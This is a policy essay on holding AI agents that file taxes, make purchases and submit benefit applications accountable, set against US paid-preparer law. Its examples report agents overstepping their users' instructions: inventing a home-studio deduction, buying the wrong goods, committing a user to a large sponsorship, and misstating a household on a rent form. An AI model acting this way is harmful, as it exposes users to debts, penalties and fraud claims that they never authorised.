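# Accountable signatories for AI agents that file, pay and apply on behalf of users

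## What a signature does when an AI agent files

An AI agent is software that takes actions for the person using it, such as submitting a form or making a payment. In 2026 people began using agents for their tax returns, shopping and paperwork, and the office or shop receiving a submission often cannot tell whether it came from an agent or was made by hand. Under one proposed remedy, every submission by an agent would carry an identifier that leads back to its source, and a named person or company, the signatory, would answer for its contents. Whether that is a good rule depends partly on what signatures already do.

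Suppose a freelance illustrator in the United States gives an agent a folder of invoices and bank statements and tells it to prepare and file her federal tax return. The agent uses a consumer filing website and enters a $4,200 expense for a home studio. She has no home studio, and no document in the folder mentions one. When the website asks for a PIN as an electronic signature, the agent enters the one she supplied at the start. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) receives the return from an ordinary consumer account, under her name, with the paid preparer section blank, so it looks to the IRS as if she did it herself. An agent whose work looks like the user's own in this way is an undeclared agent.

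### Authorising, vouching and tracing

By signing, she authorises the filing, vouches for its contents, and shows the IRS whom to pursue if the contents are false.

A signature still authorises a tax return when an AI agent files it. According to the IRS's *Common tax return mistakes to avoid*, an unsigned return is invalid and both spouses must sign a joint one, with exceptions for some members of the armed forces and for taxpayers with a valid power of attorney. The illustrator wanted a return filed and handed over her PIN for that purpose, and nobody forged anything. The IRS also holds people to returns that a human preparer completed and they signed without reading, which answers the objection that she authorised the filing of a return but not this particular one.

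A user who signs an agent's filing may be vouching for things they cannot check. On Form 1040, the main US individual return, the taxpayer declares under penalties of perjury that the return is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge and belief. The declaration is therefore only as reliable as the taxpayer's knowledge. Had the illustrator read her return, she would have caught the error about the studio, because she knows where she works. She would probably not have caught a depreciation rule applied to the wrong year. Users turn to an agent largely because they cannot check the law themselves. Michael Cutajar, an accountant who spent a year reviewing AI-generated tax workings, reports in *People Are Using AI to Do Their Taxes* (2026) that the errors "did not look like mistakes". He describes workings that used correct terminology and coherent reasoning but applied an expired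 rate.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts that the court found they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. The lawyers were trained to look up citations, so the court could fairly treat their signatures as a promise that they had done so. A layperson's signature under a page of tax law cannot fairly be treated as a promise that they checked it, regardless of what the form has them declare.

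The signature lets the IRS trace the return only to the illustrator. The IRS will write to her, and she will owe the missing tax with interest and perhaps a penalty. Nothing on the return identifies the deployer (the company that runs the agent as a service) or the developer (the company that built the underlying model), which are sometimes the same company. People who rely on an AI tool's tax advice are already in this position. PYMNTS's *As Tax Deadline Approaches, Consumers Are Going to AI Before Filing* cites a Bloomberg report of a client who got into trouble with the IRS after an AI tool wrongly advised that cryptocurrency income below $3,000 didn't have to be reported on the return. PYMNTS adds that the filer bears all the liability for such errors.

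That may be tolerable for a single return. But if the same agent put the same imaginary studio on 5,000 other returns, the IRS would see 5,000 taxpayers who each appear to have made a separate mistake, and no examiner would have a reason to connect them.

### Identification, disclosure and responsibility

One could add three things to the illustrator's return to fix this, and people easily confuse them. *Identification* is a number or cryptographic credential that leads back to the system that did the work. *Disclosure* is a statement that an AI took part. A *responsible party* is a named person or company that must answer for the return and that the IRS can penalise. A return can have any one of these without the other two.

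Identification alone could be a serial number for the agent's session, stored in a data field that examiners rarely open. The IRS could later use it to pull up every return from the same agent and find the other studios. But the number would not necessarily show an examiner that an AI was involved, and the company behind the agent may have disclaimed all responsibility in its terms of use. Many tools have a known name but nobody who accepts responsibility for them. *AI-Assisted Tax Preparation*, dakdevs' open-source project for preparing federal returns, states that its developer accepts "ZERO liability" for errors and that the user is solely responsible for the return's accuracy.

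If disclosure is the only requirement, the return has a ticked box stating that AI helped to prepare it. The examiner learns that some system was involved, but not which one or who runs it. Once a large share of filers tick the box, it also no longer helps the examiner pick out returns worth checking more closely.

Someone can be responsible for a filing even if nothing in it shows that an AI agent was involved. If an accountant reviews an agent's draft and signs it as the preparer, the IRS can pursue the accountant without knowing the agent existed. Something similar already happens. Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* reports that Martijn Lancee, an AI consultant, had Anthropic's assistant Claude turn his tax documents into a spreadsheet, checked the result and sent it to his accountant without mentioning the AI. "I'm sure he noticed," Lancee said. An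 accountant who signs a return based on such a spreadsheet is responsible for the return even if he doesn't know an AI made the spreadsheet.

In the illustrator's case, having a responsible party would give a company a direct reason to stop its agent inventing studios, and an identifier would make it possible to find the other 5,000. Disclosure looks the weakest of the three on its own, though it is the easiest to ask for.

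### A wrong purchase and a false application

Unlike tax returns, online purchases usually have no signature line. Suppose a man asks an agent to reorder the water filter for his refrigerator for under $40. The agent picks a six-pack of filters for a different model and pays $210 with the card saved in his browser. The shop receives a valid card number and the right delivery address. The saved card serves as authorisation, but it proves only that the buyer had access to it, not that the man consented to this order. Nobody has vouched for the choice of goods, and the only name on the order is the cardholder's.

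His complaint is also harder to state than the illustrator's, because he did tell the agent to buy something. Yao describes a similar case from the *New York Times* that involved more money. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that Heyneman had authorised the agent to arrange access to Davos but not to commit him to a major payment, and that a court should look in the interaction log for the point where the agent left its assigned task. In the refrigerator case, the company running the agent would probably hold that log, and the shop does not have that company's name.

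The other case concerns public money. A woman asks an agent to apply for help with her rent. The form has a question about who lives in the household. The agent finds a lease with only her name on it and states that she lives alone, but her adult son lives with her and earns a wage. The benefit office overpays her for eight months, then demands the money back and begins to ask whether she committed fraud. She would have corrected the statement immediately if the agent had asked her. She is also the user least able to repay. The agent may well have been free, perhaps provided by a charity, in which case a rule covering only paid help would not cover it.

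### What agents do now, and who checks

Tax preparation is the best-documented kind of AI filing. In accounting firms, unlike in households, a professional still gives final approval. By October 2026, Wolters Kluwer, Thomson Reuters and Black Ore had launched AI that prepares returns before a person reviews them, according to The Professions Cloud's *AI Now Prepares the Return* (2026). Accounting Today's *TaxGPT AI agent aims to complete the whole tax return* describes an agent that opens professional tax software and fills in the fields. A second AI then compares the result with the source documents, and an accountant signs off.

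The most detailed figures come from the companies that built one such system. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) reports that their agent processed 7,000 returns for a network of accounting firms in one season, with "up to 97% accuracy". At launch, only a quarter of the returns had at least 75% of their fields completed correctly; six weeks later, 86% did. About one return in seven still had more than a quarter of its fields missing or wrong, so the accountants who approved the filings had substantial corrections to make.

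When no accountant is involved, a return drafted entirely by software can look self-prepared because the user submits it by hand. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Launches AI Agent That Drafts Tax Returns* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Perplexity, an AI search company, released an agent that reads a user's documents, asks follow-up questions and drafts a federal return on official forms. In a hands-on test for PYMNTS's *Can AI Do Your Taxes?*, the agent took roughly 20 steps and arrived at a balance $66 lower than a human preparer had. It asked for a Social Security number and carried on when the testers declined to give one. The agent does not submit the return, and Perplexity describes the output as for reference only.

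Other agents can operate the filing site directly. *The Last Human Hand*, on the blog Thinking and Feeling Out Loud, gives a first-person account of tax day 2026, when Claude filled in an e-filing website screen by screen under the motto "Drive, don't decide". The writer, who has clients and some twenty years' experience, made every consequential choice, reviewed every line, ran an eight-point checklist and worked a 15-hour day. This is the same arrangement as the illustrator's, but with an expert doing the checking, and the expert did not find it quick.

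Estimates of how many people use AI for their taxes vary. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Survey of U.S. Taxpayers Who Have Filed* (2026), a March poll of 1,200 people, found that 19% had used AI to help prepare their return, as had 30% of those aged 18 to 44. MoneyLion's *How AI Is Changing the Way Americans File Taxes* (2026) cites a figure from the data company Qlik of 11% of filers using chatbots. CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* cites a poll by the software company Adobe that gave 26%, up from 11% a year earlier, but Adobe surveyed workers, and PYMNTS describes the figure as people who *plan* to use AI. People in the Bipartisan Policy Center's poll mostly used AI for advice, such as asking about rules, deciding which deductions to claim and searching for errors. Having AI do the whole job, as the illustrator did, was probably still rare in the spring of 2026. A third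 of filers (34%) had not used AI but were considering it.

Accuracy tests go out of date quickly. In July 2025 the best models correctly calculated fewer than a third of the simplified federal returns in *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a set of 51 test cases from the software company Column Tax. They used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility. The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026) reports that the *New York Times* gave four chatbots eight fictional cases early in 2026, and that they missed the correct refund or balance by more than $2,000 on average. Much stronger models have come out since, and some products now use conventional tax software for the arithmetic, so neither result is a fair estimate of a current agent's accuracy. Fewer errors would help everyone, but would also give users less reason to look for the ones that remain.

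Evidence on how closely users check what they sign is thinner, and much of it comes from companies with something to sell. *Signed Without Reading*, a survey of 1,003 US taxpayers by the electronic-signature company Sign.com, found that 44% do not fully read their tax documents before signing. Cutajar's claim that nobody checks AI-prepared returns rests on professional experience rather than a survey, and Cutajar runs a project that supplies tax rules to AI systems. In the Bipartisan Policy Center's poll, 89% of all filers, whether or not they used AI, were somewhat or very confident that their return was correct. Such high confidence, when many taxpayers do not fully read their documents, suggests that a signature is weak evidence of checking even when no agent is involved.

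### The case for a signatory, and the case against

If a company had to pay a penalty for each deduction its agent invented, it would have a reason to make the agent require a document before claiming a deduction. At present, companies often have the opposite incentive. In March, the Bloomberg Government opinion article *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* (2026) accused accounting-software companies of promoting AI tools while passing liability to clients. Some vendors do take on part of the risk. Magnetic sells a tax agent with an accuracy guarantee for all returns, according to *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (Gaetano, 2026). But a guarantee to a customer doesn't give the IRS the name of anyone responsible. California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from citing its autonomy as a defence in itself, though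 Yao points out that this leaves open how to divide the blame between user and developer. A signatory rule would settle in advance whom to ask first, and the identifier would let an investigator use one bad return to find the rest.

But these requirements would also burden people who did nothing wrong. Registration and liability cost money, and deployers will pass that cost on to users or withdraw, so the woman applying for rent support may lose her free tool. A signatory may also be held responsible for a lie that the user told the agent. If declaring an agent's involvement attracts more audits, honest users will face them. Anyone who wants a false deduction can run an agent on their own computer, have it type into the website as a person would, and declare nothing. If only careful people follow the rule, the IRS could receive declarations mostly on honest returns, with no reduction in fraud.

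Evidence from human tax preparers can partly show how serious that last worry is. The United States has long required anyone paid to prepare a federal tax return to sign it and enter an IRS number, or face a penalty. Some preparers, known as ghosts, take the fee and leave both off.

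## What the law requires of paid tax preparers

Suppose the illustrator had paid a bookkeeper $200 to do her return, and the bookkeeper had made up the home studio. Federal law would have required him to sign the return as its preparer, enter an identifying number beside his signature and give her a copy. He would face a small penalty for skipping any of these steps and a much larger one for making up the studio. Congress, the IRS and the courts have been adjusting these rules for fifty years, so anyone drafting a rule for AI agents can see how each part works.

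### Who signs, and which number they enter

The duties apply to people who are paid for the work. *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts anyone who is paid to prepare a return, help prepare it or review it. The regulation on identifying numbers is a little narrower and covers people who are paid to prepare, or help prepare, all or substantially all of a return. Neither definition depends on qualifications, and both include a retired accountant who charges neighbours $50 to do their returns but not a daughter who does her father's for free. The tax code also excludes people who provide only typing or other mechanical help, an exception that bears on whether a software company can be a preparer.

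The definition depends on payment and work, so a ghost preparer, who leaves their name off the return, has the same duties as an accountant who signs it.

If several people at a firm work on a return, the one with primary responsibility for its overall accuracy signs it. The paid preparer section of Form 1040 has space for that person's name, signature and number, and for the firm's name, address and employer number. The preparer's declaration covers only what the preparer knows. Treasury regulations generally let preparers rely in good faith on what a client tells them, but preparers must ask questions if the information looks wrong or incomplete. This partly addresses the worry that a signatory would be blamed for a user's lies, since the bookkeeper is responsible for a studio he made up but not for a convincing lie from the illustrator. For some benefits, such as the Earned Income Tax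 Credit for lower-paid workers, preparers must also follow specific due diligence rules.

The number is a Preparer Tax Identification Number (PTIN), which the IRS issues. According to Newsroom America's *IRS Urges Paid Tax Preparers to Renew PTINs for 2027* (2026), preparers must renew it every year, which takes about 15 minutes online and costs $18.75. In their online account, they can also see how many Form 1040 returns the IRS has received under their number. Preparers who filed 60 returns and see 400 have good reason to think someone else is using their PTIN.

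The IRS's *Preparer Tax Identification Number (PTIN) User Fee Update* (2025) states that only individuals can have a PTIN, so a firm's returns carry the numbers of the employees or partners who sign them. Under the current rule, a company that runs a tax agent could not put its own PTIN on the agent's returns.

The taxpayer's own duties remain. The illustrator still signs the return and owes the missing tax. The bookkeeper pays his penalty to the government, so if she wants compensation from him, she has to pursue him herself.

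### What each failure costs

GAO lists the main penalties for returns filed in 2026. The section numbers refer to the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute.

| Section | What it covers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 6109 | Duty to put the preparer's number on the return | Penalty comes from section 6695 |
| 6695(a), (b) and (c) | Failing to give the taxpayer a copy, to sign, or to enter the number | $65 per failure, up to $32,500 |
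| 6694(a) | Understating the tax by taking an unreasonable position | $1,000 or half the preparer's income from the return, whichever is greater |
| 7206 | Wilfully preparing a false or fraudulent return | Up to $100,000 ($500,000 for a corporation), three years in prison, or both |
| 7207 | Knowingly giving the IRS a fraudulent return | Up to $10,000 ($50,000 for a corporation), one year in prison, or both |
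| 7407 | Misconduct by a preparer | Court order to stop |

If the bookkeeper leaves off both his signature and his PTIN, he owes $130. Because he made up the studio, he probably also owes a penalty under section 6694(b), which covers wilful or reckless conduct. That penalty is $5,000 or 75% of the preparer's income from the return, whichever is greater, so he would owe $5,000. If he had only misjudged the law, he would owe $1,000, because the penalty would be the greater of $1,000 and half his fee, which is $100.

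So the law treats a missing name as much less serious than a wrong return, and section 6695 excuses a preparer who shows reasonable cause for the omission. This makes sense if most missing names are clerical errors, but less so if preparers leave off their names to hide wrong returns.

The IRS can impose the civil penalties in sections 6694 and 6695 itself. For the crimes in sections 7206 and 7207, prosecutors must prove the preparer's state of mind beyond a reasonable doubt. Under section 7407, the government can ask a judge to forbid particular conduct or, if a preparer keeps offending and a narrower order would not be enough, to ban that person from preparing returns. Apart from prison, a ban is the only measure in the table that stops a bad preparer from working, and the government must sue each preparer to get one.

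### How the number became compulsory

Congress created most of these duties in 1976. At first preparers identified themselves with their Social Security numbers, so every client received a copy of a return with the preparer's number on it. In 1998 Congress allowed the IRS to use a different number, and from 1999 preparers could ask for a PTIN to use instead. The PTIN therefore began as a way to protect preparers' privacy and was only later used for oversight.

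While the PTIN was optional, a preparer could use a Social Security number on some returns and a PTIN on others, so an investigator searching IRS records could miss some of that preparer's work. In 2008 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, called for a single number for each preparer. The IRS then required preparers to use a PTIN on returns filed after 2010.

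The IRS also issued regulations in 2011 that would have required preparers without a professional credential to pass a competency test, take continuing education every year and follow standards of conduct. *Opening Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (Narwold, Oliver and colleagues, 2025), a filing for preparers who are suing over PTIN fees, describes how the IRS planned to build the new eligibility criteria into the PTIN application and fund the whole programme from the fees. Under that plan, the PTIN would in effect have become a licence, because a person who failed the test could not have kept one.

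### *Loving v. IRS*

Three independent preparers sued to stop the tests and training. In January 2013 a federal district judge in Washington ruled that the IRS had no authority to impose them and ordered it to stop. The IRS asked the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to let the programme continue during the appeal, arguing that a shutdown would cost millions of dollars. The court refused that March (Carrier Management, 2013), and in February 2014 it upheld the district judge's decision in *Loving v. IRS*.

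The case depended on the meaning of an old statute that lets the Treasury regulate people who represent others before it. The IRS argued that preparing a return counts as representing the taxpayer. The court disagreed, because helping a taxpayer fill in a form does not give the preparer any power to act for the taxpayer in a dispute with the IRS. The judges also pointed to the penalties and duties that Congress had written specifically for preparers since 1976, which it would hardly have needed to pass one at a time if the IRS already had a general power to regulate the trade. The court held that Congress would have to authorise the testing of preparers, and did not say that testing was a bad idea.

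The PTIN requirement survived because it rests on a different law. Section 6109 expressly allows the Treasury to require a preparer's identifying number on a return, and as The Tax Adviser explains, the ruling left in place the regulations that require preparers to obtain and renew one. Similarly, an agency that already has power to decide what goes on a form may be able to add a field for an AI agent's identifier, but it probably cannot use that power to decide which agents may file.

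### The fight over the fee

The IRS kept charging preparers for a PTIN after it could no longer require the tests. The fee was initially $64.25 for a new PTIN and $63 for a renewal. In 2014 preparers sued over the fee, and the case became a class action for more than 700,000 people and businesses.

In June 2017 the district court ruled that the IRS could require a PTIN but could not charge for it. The D.C. Circuit reversed the ruling on the fee in *Montrois v. United States* in March 2019. It held that preparers receive a benefit for the fee, because they can put the number on returns in place of their Social Security number. Justia's summary, *Montrois v. United States* (2019), adds that the IRS had justified the fee independently of the reasons that the court rejected in *Loving*.

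In 2023 the district court found the IRS's PTIN fees for 2011 to 2017 excessive. It held that the IRS could charge preparers for issuing PTINs, maintaining the database, investigating ghost preparers and handling complaints about stolen or misused PTINs, but not for checking whether applicants were suitable or for most other compliance work. In March 2025 the court ordered the government to refund $168.7 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS to Refund Class of Tax Preparers $168.7 Million in Fees* (2025).

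Both sides appealed. In their opening brief of October 2025, the preparers ask for all the disputed fees back. They argue that the IRS calculated the unlawful share by cutting dozens of cost categories by a flat 33.3% without explaining the percentage. The D.C. Circuit had not scheduled a hearing at that point. In July 2025, it had upheld the dismissal of another PTIN suit because that suit duplicated an earlier claim (Farrell, *DC Circ. Affirms Toss Of Tax Pros' PTIN User Fee Challenge*, 2025). The pending appeal is about money, so the preparers could win it without ending the PTIN requirement.

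This litigation has produced an itemised price for a numbering system. The IRS keeps $10 of the $18.75 fee, and a contractor that processes the applications gets $8.75. The IRS expects about 2.8 million applications over three years, at a cost to itself of $28.8 million. With the contractor's share, the total is roughly $18 million a year to number a little under a million people. That is cheap, but it excludes nearly all vetting and most enforcement. A legislature that wants fees on AI agents to pay for vetting should write that into the statute, because otherwise it may also face a decade of litigation.

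### Who holds a PTIN

About 870,000 people obtained or renewed a PTIN for 2025. GAO counts 295,751 of them as tax practitioners, meaning they hold a professional credential. This group consists of 209,676 certified public accountants, 27,310 attorneys and 65,179 people in a third category, mainly enrolled agents. These counts overlap because some people hold more than one credential. The IRS itself licenses enrolled agents, generally after a three-part exam. Practitioners must follow Treasury standards of conduct, at least when they represent clients before the IRS.

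The other 575,000 or so, about two thirds of the total, are unenrolled preparers, who have no professional credential. In most states anyone can become one, whatever their education or experience. The IRS can issue them an identification number and penalise them for particular failures, but it can't require them to pass a test or take a class.

The IRS can only invite unenrolled preparers to take continuing education and agree to standards of conduct, which it does through the voluntary Annual Filing Season Program. In return, participants are listed in a public IRS directory and gain a limited right to represent clients when the IRS examines a return they prepared and signed. Of the unenrolled preparers with a PTIN for 2025, 55,619 took part, or just under one in ten, which is a poor result for a programme that offers real benefits. A voluntary register of AI agents with similar rewards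 might attract a larger share, since a large company has more to gain from a public listing than a person who prepares 40 returns a year at home.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests, reports in *Increase Awareness of the Need for IRS Oversight* that unenrolled preparers, who have no credentials, disproportionately serve lower-income taxpayers.

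Speck (2026), in *TIGTA*, a commentary on a recent report by the inspector general, notes that the IRS deliberately accepts returns even when the preparer's PTIN is not in order, because rejecting them would delay refunds for clients who had done nothing wrong. Any office that receives filings from AI agents will face the same choice when an identifier is missing or out of date. Rejecting the filing would put pressure on the deployer, but the user would miss the deadline.

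### Bills in Congress

The Taxpayer Advocate Service has asked Congress since 2002 for minimum competency standards for paid preparers. It also wants the IRS to be able to revoke the PTINs of preparers who violate such standards, which would make a PTIN similar to the licence the IRS planned in 2011. GAO has recommended since 2014 that Congress let the IRS set professional requirements for all paid preparers. Two House bills from 2025, H.R. 1983 and H.R. 6323, would authorise the Treasury to regulate paid preparers, but neither had become law when GAO reported in February 2026.

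In July 2026 a Senate committee drafted a bipartisan tax administration bill that would require continuing education for unlicensed preparers (Cohn, *Senate committee drafts wide-ranging tax administration bill*, 2026). By the start of October the Senate had passed a package of IRS reforms, the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act, by unanimous consent (O'Bannon, *AICPA Applauds Unanimous Senate Passage on Taxpayer Assistance Legislation*, 2026). The House had not acted on it by 2 October (Erb, *IRS Reform Bill Clears Senate Without Objection, Waits For House*, 2026). A continuing education requirement would be modest compared with the 2011 plan, because a preparer can sit through a class without showing any competence. But it would give the IRS a condition to impose on unlicensed preparers, for whom it can now do little more than issue identification numbers.

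### The firm's number

In the tax preparation business, the IRS already vets firms that send returns electronically. To become an authorised e-file provider, a firm applies to the IRS and names a Responsible Official, a person with authority over its e-filing operation, who must pass suitability checks. According to FedScoop, these cover whether the official has filed and paid their own taxes, whether their fingerprints match a criminal record, and what their citizenship status is. Approved firms receive an Electronic Filing Identification Number (EFIN). The IRS is supposed to keep checking after approval, but TIGTA's *The IRS Has Approved Potentially Ineligible Applicants to be Authorized e-File Providers* (2026) questions how well it screens applicants.

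Preparers who expect to file more than ten individual returns a year must generally file them electronically, so most preparers with a regular business work under an EFIN. A return can then carry both a PTIN, which identifies the person who prepared it, and an EFIN, which identifies the firm that sent it. At a small office, one person may fill both roles.

The EFIN looks like the better starting point for AI agents. A company can hold one, a named person is responsible for it, and the IRS can suspend a firm that breaks the rules, which stops it from filing electronically. A serious gap is that the checks cover whether the Responsible Official pays their taxes and has a disqualifying criminal record, but not whether the firm's returns are right. An AI company could name an official who passes these checks and still run an agent that puts made-up details, such as a nonexistent studio, on returns.

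A bill from September 2026 would require tax software to verify that an EFIN is active and authorised before anyone files a return under it (Cohn, 2026, *Lawmakers introduce bill to stop fraudulent tax returns*). The software would catch an inactive or unauthorised number before the return reached the IRS, so the IRS would not have to choose between tolerating the number and delaying someone's refund.

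### What a self-prepared return already carries

The return that the illustrator's agent filed names no preparer, but it can still be traced. The company behind the filing website is an authorised e-file provider with an EFIN, which begins the serial number of every return the company transmits. The electronic record also includes a code for the tax software, the internet address from which the filer submitted the return, and the date and time of submission.

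The IRS can use those details to find the website, and perhaps the computer, but not to tell whether a person or an agent filled in the form. If the agent ran on its deployer's servers, the internet address might belong to a data centre, which would be a clue, though thousands of unrelated customers may share that data centre. If the agent ran in a browser on the illustrator's laptop, the address would be the same as if she had filled in the form herself.

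### A number, a licence and a penalty

Federal law requires most paid preparers to have a Preparer Tax Identification Number (PTIN), which makes them identifiable, and subjects them to penalties, which give identification consequences. It does not require them to hold a licence, which would restrict who may prepare returns. An incompetent preparer with a valid PTIN may therefore continue preparing returns until a judge orders otherwise.

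An identifier for AI agents would have the same limits. Unless the rule also set conditions for filing or a penalty for false returns, the illustrator's agent could invent more studios next year and the deployer would lose nothing. Someone would have to pay that penalty. The PTIN rule assumes that a person did the work for a fee. When an agent does the work, the person or company liable could be the user, the company that runs the agent or the company that built its model, and each can blame the other two.

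## Choosing who answers for an agent's filing

The IRS faced an early version of this question in 1985, when people had begun to buy programs that filled in tax returns. It decided that the company behind such a program could count as a tax preparer, liable for errors in returns it had never seen, but did not have to sign those returns. That compromise is harder to defend for an AI agent, which does much more of the work.

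### Two rulings from 1985

A revenue ruling is the IRS's published view of how the law applies to particular facts, and courts need not follow it. *Rev. Rul. 85-189* (1985) concerns a company that wrote a program for completing Form 1040 and sold it to the public. The program was designed for people who knew no tax law. It explained what belonged on each line, worked out which deductions and credits the customer could claim, and printed the figures. One customer used it for a 1983 return without any help from the company.

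The program was a year out of date. From 1983, anyone who claimed an investment credit on equipment had to subtract half the credit from the equipment's cost before calculating depreciation. For a $10,000 machine with a $1,000 credit, the program should have depreciated $9,500, but it used the full $10,000, so the customer paid too little tax.

The IRS held that the company was a preparer, even though nobody there had seen the return, because it had put substantive tax instructions into the program. The program determined how a tax rule applied to the customer's facts, which is more than mechanical help such as typing. As a preparer, the company could owe a penalty for the understated tax. Before imposing one, the IRS would consider the kind of error, how often the company made such errors, how much they mattered, and the company's normal office practice.

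But the IRS found reasonable cause for the missing signature and number, because the company "had no involvement with the actual preparation of the return". The company was still liable for errors in the return, even though it had not signed it.

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 85-187* (1985) concerned the same depreciation error in a firm's service for accountants and lawyers. The practitioner questioned the client, decided how to classify income and which deductions to allow, and sent the firm a worksheet. The firm's employees typed it into a computer, which produced a finished return for the practitioner to sign. The IRS held that the practitioner and the firm were both preparers. The practitioner had to sign the return and enter a number because he or she had primary responsibility for its overall accuracy. The firm could still owe a penalty for its program's mistake. *Rev. Rul. 85-188* (1985) applied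 similar reasoning to a farmers' credit association whose computer service produced only the farm schedule, provided that schedule was a substantial part of the member's return.

Accounting firms that use AI agents today work much like the practitioner in the second ruling, while the illustrator, who has no accountant, is closer to the customer in the first ruling.

### Whether the rulings still hold

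In 2008 the Treasury and the IRS rewrote the definition of a tax return preparer. The Treasury Department's *Tax return preparer*, the regulation now in force, defines a *signing preparer* as the individual with primary responsibility for the return's overall accuracy. A *nonsigning preparer* is anyone else who prepares all or a substantial portion of the return. Both can owe penalties for a wrong return, but only a signing preparer can owe one for a missing signature or identifying number.

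The holding that a software company can be a preparer probably still stands. It relied on an older rule that a person is a preparer, even without handling the return, if they give the taxpayer enough information and advice to make finishing it "largely a mechanical or clerical matter". The 2008 regulation keeps that rule in nearly the same words. The IRS (2008) did not mention software when it explained the new definitions, which suggests it did not mean to overturn a ruling about software. An older IRS penalty manual listed companies whose programs make substantive tax determinations among preparers, "including nonsigning preparers". The Treasury Department's *Tax return preparer* (2025), a regulation for a different tax, still refers readers to the same definition. However, none of these sources is a court decision, and a deployer with good lawyers would contest the point.

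In 1985 the company needed an excuse not to sign. Since 2008 a signing preparer has had to be an individual, so a company cannot be one, however involved it was. It also cannot get a PTIN or share an employee's, because each preparer must have their own, according to the IRS's *Frequently asked questions*. Under the Treasury Department's *Tax return preparers furnishing identifying numbers for returns or claims for refund*, a firm's employer number goes on a return only when the firm employs, or is associated with, an individual preparer. A return prepared entirely by an agent therefore carries neither a PTIN nor an employer number.

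The IRS could argue that some manager at the deployer is the individual with primary responsibility. When nobody at a firm signed a return, the 2008 rules generally penalise the nonsigning preparer who had overall supervisory responsibility for the mistaken position. At an AI company, that might be the head of the tax product, who has never heard of the illustrator. Penalising that person seems a poor way to address a decision the company made when it designed the product.

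### An agent on its provider's servers

Suppose the illustrator's agent is part of a general AI assistant that costs her $20 a month and runs on the deployer's servers. The deployer might first argue that it isn't a preparer because its agent gave only mechanical assistance.

The Treasury's rules on PTINs describe an employee who types clients' information into tax software. Her work is clerical, even though she must judge which field to use, because she has no say in the client's tax position. If she also interviews clients and decides the amount and character of the entries, she becomes a preparer, even if she relies on software to do it. An agent is like the typist when it copies in figures the illustrator has chosen, but like the preparer when it decides that the illustrator has a home studio costing $4,200.

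The deployer could reply that its agent does both jobs, depending on what the user asks, and that it can't know in advance which one a session will involve. That is a reason to check each session's log rather than exempt the product. The IRS is cautious even about people in this position. When asked whether four associates who take clients through interview-style software need PTINs, it says the answer depends on whether they make determinations that affect the tax.

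"Involvement" is harder to decide. In 1985 the customer supplied the facts and the program applied the law to them. The illustrator's agent picked out facts from her papers, made one up, applied the law and typed in the result, all on the deployer's machines. This looks more like the service for practitioners, which processed each client's data itself, except that in her case no practitioner had made the decisions first.

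The deployer can respond that no employee took part and that a tax company does not sign a customer's return merely because its website runs on company servers. The IRS has also long counted software users separately from preparers' clients. According to its *Return Preparer Review* (2009), over 80% of individual returns for 2007 and 2008 came from paid preparers or from taxpayers using consumer software. This argument is partly persuasive, and it suggests that server location is a bad test. A better test is who answered the questions. Here the agent decided whether to claim a home office, a choice the user makes on an ordinary tax website.

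Compensation depends more on how the deployer sells the service. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 86-55* (1986) concerned a used car dealer who completed customers' tax returns without charging a separate fee and put their refunds towards the down payment. The IRS held that this was a "package deal" in which the price of the car included the dealer's pay for the return. By that reasoning, some of the illustrator's $20 pays for her tax return.

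But the dealer advertised the tax help to sell cars, while the deployer charges the same $20 to a subscriber who only wants recipes. The regulation exempts anyone who prepares a return with no explicit or implicit agreement for compensation. The package-deal argument therefore looks strong if the deployer advertises that its assistant can do taxes, weaker if it never mentions tax, and weaker still for a free version. A test based on payment would also give deployers a reason to offer tax help free and earn their money elsewhere.

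The last exception is for small amounts. For a nonsigning preparer, a portion of a return is not substantial if the amounts involved are below $10,000, or if they are below both $400,000 and 20% of the taxpayer's adjusted gross income. An agent that completes a freelancer's whole return will normally exceed those limits. A chatbot that only advised the illustrator to deduct $4,200 for a studio would stay below them, so its company would not be a preparer. If the chatbot gave the same advice to the 5,000 other filers, the false deductions would total about $21 million, but the company would still be under the limit on every return. The threshold suits a human adviser with a few hundred clients, but it doesn't account for the same mistake repeated on thousands of returns.

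The deployer of an agent that filled in the whole return is probably a nonsigning preparer, at least if it sells the agent partly for tax work. The IRS could penalise the deployer for the studio but could not require its name on the return. Existing law may therefore already supply a responsible party, but the IRS would have to identify it without help from the return.

### What the user can blame on the agent

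Whether the agent counts as a preparer or as software also affects the illustrator's own penalty. Procedurally Taxing's *Honest mistakes happen but a two million dollar difference in mortgage interest* explains that taxpayers who gave a paid preparer all the necessary information can generally avoid a penalty for the preparer's mistake, but they must still review the return and catch obvious errors.

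People who use software have a harder time excusing errors on their tax returns. The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer cannot blame software* describes a 2017 case in which Barry Bulakites, an insurance consultant, blamed TurboTax for deductions that the IRS had disallowed. The Tax Court rejected the excuse. Mitchell Williams' *The Case Against Do-It-Yourself Tax Returns* quotes the rule from the case that misusing tax software, even accidentally, is no defence to an accuracy penalty.

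Wood LLP notes that in an earlier case, *Olsen v. Commissioner*, the Tax Court distinguished software errors from users' data-entry errors. An agent blurs this distinction because the software enters the data. In *The TurboTax Defense* (2014), Mock and Shurtz argued that the courts had missed a chance to clarify when a user may blame software, and that the Treasury should issue detailed guidelines.

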